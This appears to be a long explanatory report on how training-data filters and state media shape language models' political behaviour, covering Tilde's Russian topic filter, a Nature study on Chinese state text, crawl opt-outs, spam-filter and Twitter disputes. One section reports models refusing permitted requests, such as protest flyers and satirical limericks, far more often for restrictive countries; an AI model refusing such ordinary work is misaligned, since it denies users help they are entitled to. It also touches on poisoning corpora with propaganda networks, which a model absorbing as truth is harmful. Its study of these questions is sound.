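After blocking the websites, Tilde's developers still found strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. So they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5 percent of Russian documents. They didn't apply the topic filter to any other language.

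The sorting method, latent Dirichlet allocation, dates from 2003 and finds topics by looking for words that tend to appear in the same documents. A developer chooses the number of topics, and the program starts with a rough estimate of them and repeatedly adjusts it. One topic might give high probabilities to "goal", "coach" and "league", and another to "army", "front" and "missile". The program doesn't name the topics, so a person usually reads the most prominent words in each one and decides what it is about.

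The method treats each document as a mixture of topics. The probability that a word appears is a sum over all 200 of them:

P(word | document) = Σ (topic's share of the document) × P(word | topic)

If a post is 70 percent about war and 30 percent about soccer, "missile" should appear more often than "coach". The program searches for the topic shares and word probabilities that best explain the words in the corpus.

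Those words are its only evidence. It has no information about who wrote a document, which website published it or whether the author lives in Moscow or Berlin. It can't tell a paid propagandist from a volunteer. The standard version ignores even the order of the words, so these two sentences are identical to it:

- The army liberated the city; nobody occupied it.
- The army occupied the city; nobody liberated it.

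Word choice sometimes reveals a writer's position. Russian officials call the invasion a "special military operation", while its opponents call it a war. With 200 clusters, the program may have partly separated the two camps' writing. But Tilde chose which clusters to delete by their subject, so it would have removed the writing of both camps.

In the dispute over the wells, a filter like this would delete every page about wind farms, including the contractor's fake articles, the farmer's post and any study of the groundwater.

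### Tilde's argument

Tilde argues that Russian law punishes dissent, so Russian web text on these subjects is one-sided, and training on it would teach the model the state's view. The last claim is the weakest part of the argument.

Much of the text in Tilde's corpus is older than Russia's harsh 2022 laws on speech. Under amendments from March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war face up to 15 years in prison. A December 2022 law widened the ban on "LGBT propaganda", and Tilde says this effectively criminalized any public disagreement with the state on the subject. But one of the corpus's main sources, MADLAD-400, uses only crawls available by August 2022. Russians who wrote about the annexation of Crimea in 2014 faced pressure, but not these penalties.

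Recent Russian text on the war plausibly leans heavily toward the state's position, though Tilde doesn't report measuring how heavily. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research center, compared official statements, Telegram channels and weekend television in Russia on six events, including the 2022 mobilization. It found that a significant part of the content deviated to some extent from official narratives. This suggests that Russian text contains more than one viewpoint, though deviating from the official narrative doesn't necessarily mean opposing the war, since some of the army's loudest critics want it to fight harder.

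Tilde also says that its other languages come from media environments where people can express a range of views. One of those languages is Turkish, and Turkey has jailed many journalists. Since 2022, Turkish law has also allowed up to three years in prison for spreading false information. Repression in Russia is much worse, but if legal pressure on writers justifies a topic filter, a developer needs to say how much pressure is enough. Without that threshold, it looks as though Tilde chose which language to filter before settling on a reason.

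Even if every claim about Russian text were true, removing these topics wouldn't necessarily make the model less biased. Suppose 80 percent of the Russian documents about the war support the government and 20 percent oppose it. The topic filter removes both groups, so it doesn't correct the imbalance. The model learns about the war mostly from other languages, which is presumably what Tilde wanted. It may learn the basic facts better that way, but it will learn much less about how Russians argue with each other.

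Some Russian text about the war will also remain, and it may be more one-sided than what Tilde removed. A school website that mentions a patriotic assembly would probably be placed in a cluster about education. An essay against the war is entirely about the war, so the filter is more likely to remove it.

Tilde's strongest point is that Russian web text will make support for the war look more common than it is if opponents keep quiet for fear of prison. A fake network creates a similar false impression when a few people pose as a crowd. But the people who write in support of the war are mostly who they appear to be, and the distortion comes from the opponents' silence. Deleting the topic can't restore what those opponents would have written, and it also removes what other opponents wrote despite the risk.

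The evidence Tilde cites for its "extra-special filtering" also supports blocking websites more than removing topics. It consists mainly of reports on the Pravda network, including NewsGuard's chatbot audit, and Tilde had already blocked the network's sites. The next section covers the separate question of whether openly published state media can shift a model's answers.

### The Russian writers who disagree

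Many people who write in Russian are outside the reach of Russian law. Meduza, one of the best-known independent Russian news sites, is based in Riga, as Tilde is. The Insider also publishes in Russian from abroad. Both outlets cover the war in detail, and their reporting would fall into the clusters that Tilde deleted. So would posts by Ukrainians who write in Russian about the shelling of their own cities.

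Other people still in Russia write despite the risk, or wrote before it became so great. A gay teenager asking for advice on a forum is not part of a propaganda campaign, and neither is a historian who documents Stalin's purges, another subject on which the Russian state has strong views. Tilde mentions no exception for independent writers in its description of the step, although it could have kept articles from outlets it trusted.

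An invented example gives a sense of the possible scale. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 Russian documents and a topic filter removes 5 percent of them, or 50,000. Nobody knows how many of those would be the work of independent writers, so take a range of 10 to 40 percent:

- 50,000 × 0.10 = 5,000 documents
- 50,000 × 0.40 = 20,000 documents

The developer would lose between 5,000 and 20,000 authentic documents by independent writers. These make up at most 2 percent of the Russian text, but they are the documents most likely to dispute the state's account, and the filter could remove nearly all such documents.

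The full loss of authentic speech would be larger. Many of the other 30,000 to 45,000 documents would come from people who sincerely support the war, or from people like a retired teacher who writes about Napoleon. Their opinions may be wrong or ugly, but they aren't fake. A developer might still want to remove some of this text, such as anti-LGBT hate speech, but it would then be filtering for harmful content and should use a filter that can detect it.

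### What Tilde disclosed and what it didn't test

Tilde deserves credit for publishing the method, the four subjects and the share of documents removed. It wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had used such an approach in training a language model before, and that the approach "therefore warrants broader discussion". A company that wanted to avoid criticism could have left the topic filter out of its report, and outsiders would have had great difficulty detecting it.

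Tilde's description of the topic filter doesn't give the keywords or the number of clusters it deleted, so readers can't check how much ordinary history was removed along with the propaganda. The model's download page, *TildeOpen 30b*, links to the report but doesn't mention the filter, so a developer who downloads the model there to build a Russian-language product could easily miss it.

Tilde acknowledges that filtering Russian so strictly may deprive the model of "societal and cultural nuances", including some from public discussion on forums. It also warns that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. Tilde did not systematically review political bias, and it says the cost of training ruled out meaningful comparisons between models built with different choices. So there is no evidence on whether the topic filter made the model more or less biased.

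The company says it skipped the bias review because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages and translated American ones would give misleading results. That is reasonable for Latvian, but a test that includes Russian has since appeared. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes a benchmark by the Estonian Language Institute and Propastop, a volunteer group that counters propaganda. The benchmark covers 14 categories of Russian influence, with neutral, leading and malicious questions in English, Estonian and Russian.

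Tilde would have to adapt those questions for a base model, for example by turning them into unfinished sentences like the ones Tam gave Llama. Such a test could show whether TildeOpen repeats the Kremlin's claims in Russian. To find out what the model lost because of the topic filter, Tilde would also have to test whether it can explain, in Russian, why some Russians oppose the war.

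## State media in training data

Openly state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua News Agency are authentic speakers, so a filter for fake sources should leave them in. An unfiltered corpus still isn't neutral, because when a government silences its critics, web text will make support for it look more common than it is. Tilde makes this point about Russian, but it applies to any such government. These governments can also publish large amounts of text and make it free to read.

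Tilde responded by deleting whole subjects. Later research shows more clearly how much official text gets into a corpus and how it affects a model.

### Official wording in Chinese web text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) combines six studies of how government control of the press affects AI models. The researchers began by measuring how much official Chinese text a training corpus contains.

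They compared two collections of such text with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. One collection holds about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work by some of the same researchers had traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A program looked for shared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match when the overlap passed a threshold. Two people checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other 95 percent.

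About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that named certain leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

Waight and colleagues also say that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. That comparison counts only pages at Wikipedia's own web address. When they also counted copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites, using the same search method as for the official text, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

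Some of the scripted articles are inauthentic speech. A commercial newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting hides who wrote it, and when many papers print the same script, readers may think that many journalists reached the same conclusion. The articles on Xuexi Qiangguo are authentic, because the app's users know whose views they are reading. A lab could therefore have good grounds for removing some of a government's text as fake, but not the rest.

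### Where the matching text came from

A lab might try to remove official text by blocking government and news sites. Waight and colleagues checked the web addresses of the matched documents against Chinese government domains and a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites. Only 12.2 percent of the matches came from these sites. The true share is probably higher, since the list must have missed some sites. But the same sites supplied 7.64 percent of all the Chinese documents, so they were not much more common among the matches than in the Chinese data overall.

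If those shares hold for the whole Chinese part of the corpus, a blocklist of these sites would have roughly this effect:

- It would remove 189.5 million × 0.0764 ≈ 14.5 million documents.
- Of these, 3.1 million × 0.122 ≈ 380,000 would match official text.
- It would miss the other 2.7 million matching documents.

About 97 percent of the text the blocklist removed would not match either collection. Some of it would still be state-controlled reporting, because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese government publishes. But a lab would delete a lot of text to catch about an eighth of what it was looking for.

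The ten websites with the most matches include Xinhua and a news site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matched documents shared only some passages with the official text, and many were web pages that mixed unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think that crawlers picked up some scripts from newspapers that had to print them, but that more often the matches arose because standard official wording had spread across the Chinese internet.

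A filter that matched text instead of web addresses would find the 2.7 million documents that the blocklist missed. But a match doesn't show why somebody used the words, so the filter could also catch real people and businesses speaking for themselves. A company might post a paragraph about the latest Party congress to stay on good terms with local officials, a student might paste set phrases into an essay, and a critic might quote a long passage from a speech to criticize it. For some leaders, the filter would delete nearly a quarter of the documents that mention them, including much of what ordinary people had written.

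Deleting only the repeated passages, as Olmo 3's developers do, would cause less damage than deleting whole documents. It would reduce the number of copies of a government script without requiring anyone at the lab to judge its content. It is only a partial remedy, because CulturaX had already been deduplicated and still contained the matches.

### What the text does to a model

Waight and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorized text, much as DFRLab had tested Llama. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the official collections and gave each model the first half. The models came close to reproducing the second half between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. It is less clear where the models saw the official phrases, because these circulate so widely that a model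 could have learned them from the fiction site.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar subjects, and ordinary web text that didn't match the official collections. They then used English examples to teach each version to follow instructions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

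After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The researchers also asked the original model and three others, each trained on 64,000 documents of a single kind, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy.

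The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers moved in the government's favor, not how far. A model whose answers had become only slightly more favorable could still be rated more favorable in most of the comparisons. The scripts also had an unusual advantage in the experiment, because they were almost the only Chinese text the model was trained on and they came at the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues therefore describe the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They did repeat the experiment with Llama 3.1.

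The effect also survived instruction-following training, which had removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their models. One possible reason is that Waight and colleagues used English examples for this training but asked their questions in Chinese.

The ordinary web text also made the model more favorable to the government, though less so than the scripts did. This sample excluded documents that matched official text, so even a filter that caught every script would probably leave some of this effect.

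### The same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, so if Chinese state media had influenced commercial models, the models should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each was originally written in. Nine research assistants compared answers from GPT-3.5, and on average 75.3 percent of them picked the one originally written in Chinese as more favorable to China. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce. When AI models judged the answers, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Questions from real users that mentioned Xi or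 the Communist Party gave similar results.

The researchers studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language. They put about 134 questions on each country to four models, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favored the people in power than the English answers did. In the freest countries the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed. This is the researchers' best evidence against the explanation that people everywhere may write more warmly about their country in their own language, since the pattern should then have appeared in Norway and Denmark too. The pattern also didn't appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China.

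This is still a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some benign. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their argument is persuasive, but the comparison can't separate the influence of what state outlets published from that of what everybody else was afraid to write.

The researchers also believe the influence has so far been unintentional. They wrote in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they had no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence the models, though they expect governments to try. Chinese officials presumably wrote most of these scripts for newspaper readers, so they are not LLM grooming.

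The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers reran their tests on newer ones and put the results on a website. The website's *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists.

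The new numbers aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the researchers changed the judges and left out questions that a model refused to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the questions in at least one language. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also reproduced more of the official phrases, but part of the increase may come from the clearer instructions they received to continue the text.

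Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss bias, because a small gap can mean that the model is fair in both languages or slanted in both. In one of the new results, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, showed only a small gap between its Chinese and English answers because its English answers were already strongly favorable to Beijing.

### Independent outlets are leaving the crawl

State media also gain influence when other publishers withdraw their content. In October 2026 Li and colleagues released a dataset of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, taken from training corpora built on Common Crawl. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media but label them independent, because the government doesn't direct their reporting. They label the other outlets controlled.

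Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole shrank over the same period, from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages. Multiplying the figures gives each group's approximate share of the whole English corpus:

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
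| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets make up only a slightly larger share of the corpus than in 2013, while independent outlets have almost disappeared from it. The number of controlled pages more than doubled in 2016, but the recent jump to 93 percent reflects the loss of independent publishers that opted out of crawlers after mid-2024.

A publisher blocks a crawler by naming it in a text file on its website, and Common Crawl respects such requests. Many news organizations have good reason to block crawlers because they want AI companies to pay for their work, and The New York Times has gone to court over this. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have not faced the same financial pressure and often don't charge their readers. A lab that uses everything it is allowed to crawl will therefore unintentionally collect less and less independent reporting.

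The consequences are probably largest in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, most of the state media pages come from outlets labeled controlled, and almost none come from outlets labeled independent.

A lab can correct this by adding text instead of removing it. Paying independent publishers for their archives could restore much of what the crawlers have lost. Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how mixing sources affects a model. They had four older models answer questions about territorial disputes after retrieving articles from state media. Articles from only one country shifted the answers toward that country's claims. Articles from all the countries in a dispute made the answers more consistent across languages, but the answers also agreed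 less often with Wikipedia. Adding rival state outlets may therefore make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, which is a reason to spend the money on independent reporting.

### Who decides that an outlet is controlled

Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. They merged its seven levels into two and applied the 2025 ratings to articles from every year.

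In 2025 the database changed its label for the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The new label may well be right for 2025, when the Trump administration began dismantling the agency. But the dataset also applies it to a Voice of America report from 2014, whose text has not changed.

This one change relabeled about 9.2 million English pages, which put the United States ahead of Russia:

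| Country | English pages labeled controlled |
|---|---|
| United States | 9.2 million (none under the 2024 labels) |
| Russia | 8.3 million |
| Singapore | 4.6 million |
| South Africa | 3.8 million |
| Qatar | 3.6 million |
| China | 2.4 million |

If a lab had used the 2025 labels as a blocklist, it would have deleted more American pages than Russian ones, and almost twice as many from Singapore as from China. With the 2024 labels, it would have kept every American page. In both cases, the database's editors would have decided whether to keep Voice of America, and the lab might not have noticed. The 2025 blocklist would also have treated Radio Free Asia the same as Xinhua, although Radio Free Asia has long reported on subjects that Xinhua avoids, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs.

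Like Latvia's list, such a blocklist would remove text unrelated to governments, including an article in the dataset, from the South African site IOL, about a new album by the Afrobeats star Davido.

Li and colleagues built the dataset for research and don't propose using it as a blocklist. They disclose the American relabeling and checked their main result against the 2022 labels. With those labels, the controlled share still rose from 33 to 82 percent. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the American relabeling, but the final figure differs by 11 points depending on which year's labels are used.

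A lab that uses such labels should at least give each article the rating its outlet had at the time of publication, as Li and colleagues plan to do in later work. It should also decide separately whether to remove the article, because articles from a "controlled" outlet aren't necessarily fake.

### Refusals that nobody has traced to a cause

Some models are also less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies. One of the companies is Meta, which funds the Board to rule on disputed posts on its platforms. In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked the models, in English and from an Australian internet address, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and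 Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Someone in Brisbane who wanted to protest against the Saudi government would therefore have got less help than someone protesting against the British government, though Australian law allows both.

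The Oversight Board says it can't determine what caused the refusals. They could come from the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture of these, so the test doesn't establish that state media have tilted the training data. Osmonbekov (2026) discusses the test alongside the *Nature* paper in a Fortune article, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, and notes that neither shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing.

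Several results suggest causes other than the training corpus. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive countries and 30 percent about the restrictive ones. Their developers probably trained both on much of the same web text, so such a large gap more likely reflects what the companies did afterward. The Board also suspects that later training explains the more consistent patterns. Models sometimes cited a reason for refusing, such as Thailand's law against insulting the king, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of the cause.

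The opinions in the models' answers don't look much like propaganda either. When the models gave a yes or no answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive countries than those of the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but 57 percent of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for the permissive countries. That looks more like caution about the user's safety than admiration for the government.

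Taiwan's refusal rate is harder to explain. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet its rate was the fifth-highest of the ten, above at least one of the restrictive countries, possibly Turkey. A model might refuse this often if it had learned, from the corpus or from later training, to be careful with anything involving China.

Deleting state media might therefore not stop these refusals. Before trying this, a lab should compare its base model with the finished assistant, as Tam did with partisan answers, to see when in training the difference between countries appears. The companies in the Board's test can run that comparison on their own models. Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

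## Neutral filters with uneven political effects

A filter has an uneven effect when its rules don't mention politics but it removes more speech from one political side than from the other. The rules may be biased, as the side that loses more usually says, or they may be fair and that side may break them more often. Readers can't tell which from the number of removals.

Since 2022, the Republican Party has accused Google of sending its fundraising emails to Gmail users' spam folders while letting Democratic ones through.

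### The study behind the complaint

The accusation is based largely on an experiment at North Carolina State University. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for mail from 236 candidates in the 2020 elections, and collected about 318,000 messages over five months. They left 22 accounts on each service untouched so that user actions would not influence the filter.

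In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6 percent of Republican emails as spam and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. The other two services marked a larger share of Democratic emails. Outlook marked 95.8 percent of Democratic emails and 75.4 percent of Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails. Republican complaints in 2022 focused on Gmail.

Because the two parties send different emails, the researchers also compared messages of similar length, number of links, use of capital letters and other such features, and then messages on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, so differences in style or topic alone are unlikely to explain it.

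But the comparison left out how the senders behaved. Google (2022) told regulators that its filter uses the sender's internet address and domain, whether the sender has authenticated itself, and above all what users do with the mail. The researchers considered the sender's internet address but set it aside, because four large marketing firms sent over 80 percent of each party's messages. Knowing which firm sent a message doesn't reveal whether the campaign bought its mailing list or kept writing to people who had complained.

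User behavior affects Gmail's filtering. When the researchers repeatedly moved every message from the spam folder to the inbox, Gmail's spam rate for Republican mail fell to 5.3 percent, though they tried this on only four accounts. *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*, an article by the Republican fundraising platform WinRed, says instead that Gmail kept filtering messages after Republican staffers had moved them.

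Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the filter may also have learned from other voters who marked campaign emails as spam. If so, Gmail's engineers could have written a rule with no political content and still produced a filter that reflected users' politics. A user who reports a message because he dislikes the candidate sends the filter the same signal as one who never signed up for the emails.

It is also hard to say how many of the filter's decisions were mistakes. Every email in the spam folder could count as an error because the accounts had subscribed to everything, but Google defines spam as mail the user doesn't want, and the accounts had no real users. The researchers wrote that they had no reason to think any of the companies had acted deliberately.

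### What regulators and judges decided

In April 2022 three Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate donation to Joe Biden's campaign. In January 2023 all six commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint.

The FEC's legal analysis, *MUR 7991* (2023), separates the effect of Gmail's spam filter from its purpose. It accepts for the sake of argument that the filter had a "disparate impact" on the parties, and it notes that Google never explained the gap in any detail. But under campaign finance law, a service that helps a candidate is a donation only if the company provides it to influence an election. The commissioners believed Google's claim that it filters spam to make Gmail a better product.

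The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued, alleging that Google had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*, a judge dismissed the case because Section 230 protects good-faith efforts to block spam and the RNC had too little evidence of bad faith. When the RNC tried again with new allegations, the judge rejected Google's Section 230 defense but dismissed the case anyway, as law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*.

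The RNC made one argument that bears directly on bias. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the RNC's claim that Google's own data showed its spam rate was within Google's suggested limits. If Google had filtered the RNC's emails but not those of Democratic senders with similar spam rates, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

Google won at every stage, but no court tested the claim, and nobody established why its filter treated the parties so differently. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, mostly because the RNC wasn't a Gmail user and Google provides filtering for its users. The judges added that letting senders sue for negligence could discourage useful spam filtering. A blogger whose posts an AI lab drops from a corpus would probably have a similar problem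 in court, since he isn't the lab's customer either.

### The fight over WinRed's links

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when the New York Post reported that Gmail was flagging emails with links to WinRed but not those from ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson (2025) warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law. His letter relied on press reports and complaints and included no test of its own.

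A week later, Krebs on Security (2025) published evidence of a difference between the two platforms' mail. Anti-spam companies keep "spamtraps", email addresses that nobody uses or signs up for anything. A sender who hits one has probably bought a list or scraped addresses from the web. An Estonian company that runs such traps recorded nearly four times as many hits from WinRed emails as from ActBlue emails in the last week of July. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, reported the same pattern and said his company didn't care whether a message was political.

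That is decent evidence of unequal behavior, but it doesn't show that the filter is unbiased. The counts don't adjust for how much mail each side sent. Many campaigns also share WinRed, so if a few careless ones get its web address onto a blocklist, emails from a careful campaign that links to the same address are affected too. Townhall (2026) reproduces an example from Inbox.GOP, a project that monitors filtering of Republican mail, in which Gmail warned users that an email linking to a WinRed page from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee was dangerous.

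WinRed's more serious charge is that the blocklists Google consulted had labeled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If a blocklist company used that label to decide what to block, its rule was not neutral, and Google would have applied the company's political judgment without making one itself.

*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports that Google stopped using one popular blocklist on September 15, 2025. It also describes a study by economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that filtering in 2025 cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first gift made from an email. The effect also appeared at Outlook and Yahoo, so politics at Google can't be the whole explanation. The estimate also doesn't show that the filtering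 was wrong, because a spam filter that correctly blocks unsolicited mail can still reduce a party's donations.

The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that even a justified filter leaves a few companies with unaccountable power over political communication. This point is fair whether or not the filter is biased.

In August 2026 Google announced that campaigns of any party could bypass Gmail's spam filter starting on September 8. To qualify, a sender must register with election authorities, pass an identity check by a nonprofit, and keep the share of its messages that users mark as spam below 0.3 percent over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*).

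The first two conditions concern who is speaking, and the third concerns conduct, at least if users report spam for reasons other than politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes Republican strategist Amanda Elliott, who expects the program to show whether her party's emails land in spam because of politics or because of "a subpar email program". It may well show this if Google publishes how many senders from each party fail to meet the conditions.

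### Suspensions on Twitter

A study of Twitter shows why uneven penalties are weak evidence of bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tracked 9,000 politically active users who had shared a pro-Trump or pro-Biden hashtag before the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended the pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as the pro-Biden users, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*.

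The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and fact-checkers may lean left, as Reason objected. So the researchers also used ratings of 60 news sites by a group of ordinary people balanced between the parties. By that measure, the pro-Trump users shared about four times as many low-quality links (MIT Sloan, 2024). The difference persisted when only Republicans rated the sites.

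In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found a similar pattern without rating news sites. They used Community Notes, in which X users write corrections to posts that appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. These users flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones.

So a company that enforced a neutral rule against low-quality news would have penalized more Trump supporters, and the 4.4 figure alone doesn't show whether Twitter was biased. The researchers didn't know Twitter's reasons for each suspension, and a biased company could have produced the same totals. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, which collected replies from fourteen researchers, nevertheless summarizes the evidence as favoring the explanation that conservatives share more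 from untrustworthy sources.

This explanation wouldn't help a lab whose filter for inauthentic speech removed more conservative text. The lab would need to show that there was more inauthentic speech on the conservative side, and evidence about low-quality news sites doesn't show that.

### The political balance of training corpora

Filters for training data have had uneven effects for years. When Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl in 2019, they left out every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual and obscene terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that this removed about 42 percent of documents in African American English but only about 6 percent in white American English. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and found that it gave lower scores to rural student newspapers, and rural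 America mostly votes Republican. Neither filter had a political rule, and the two probably hurt different parties.

Ceron and colleagues made the broadest count of the political content that remains after filtering. They used language models to label samples from several open corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about one document in twenty was political.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
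|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3's main training corpus | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | More selective mix for the end of Olmo 3's training | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2's corpus | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia's corpus | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's example answers | Later training | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's preferred answers | Later training | 4.46 |

On a test set of news articles, the labeling models recognized 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets pointed the same way for the three web corpora where the researchers could check.

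None of this shows that filters caused the imbalance. People may publish more left-leaning text on the open web, and a neutral filter would preserve that imbalance. The two least curated corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile, have higher ratios than the two built for Olmo 3. But the corpora draw on different sources, so this difference doesn't prove that filtering reduced the lean. A lab could measure each filter's effect by applying the same labels to its text before and after that filter.

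The link to model behavior is also weaker than the average correlation of 0.88 suggests. Each correlation uses only eight policy issues, and the one for Pythia was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The stances in the four main corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it never saw almost as well as the one it was trained on.

Another 2026 study, by You and colleagues, searched C4 for political content using keywords on very specific topics. Ceron and colleagues used broad policy areas instead, which makes it easier to compare corpora and countries. They also found that the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities were a main topic only in left-leaning documents, while gun laws and Christianity were main topics only in right-leaning ones. A topic filter like Tilde's would therefore affect left-leaning and right-leaning documents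 unevenly, even if it treated every document on the topic identically.

Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. To reach equal numbers, a lab would have to delete sincere text or duplicate documents, and it would then be choosing the political balance directly.

### Mistaking people for bots

Filters for fake speakers can have uneven effects too. Mosleh and colleagues found that the pro-Trump users also had higher estimated odds of being bots, which might justify some of the suspensions if such estimates were reliable.

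Many researchers have relied on Botometer, a program from Indiana University that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it in 2020 on known bots and on American and German politicians. They found that the scores were imprecise, changed over time and were less reliable for German accounts. In 2022 Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and could not confirm that any of them were, though a good bot might fool a human inspector. Botometer's developers reply that no single cutoff suits every study and that a score can't settle whether an individual account is a bot. But a filter needs a cutoff, because it must either keep or remove each comment.

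Human judges also make mistakes that vary with their politics. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2021), Harry Yan and colleagues asked 656 people to tell bots from humans. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans. A detector trained on such judgments would make errors that depend partly on the politics of the people the lab hired as judges.

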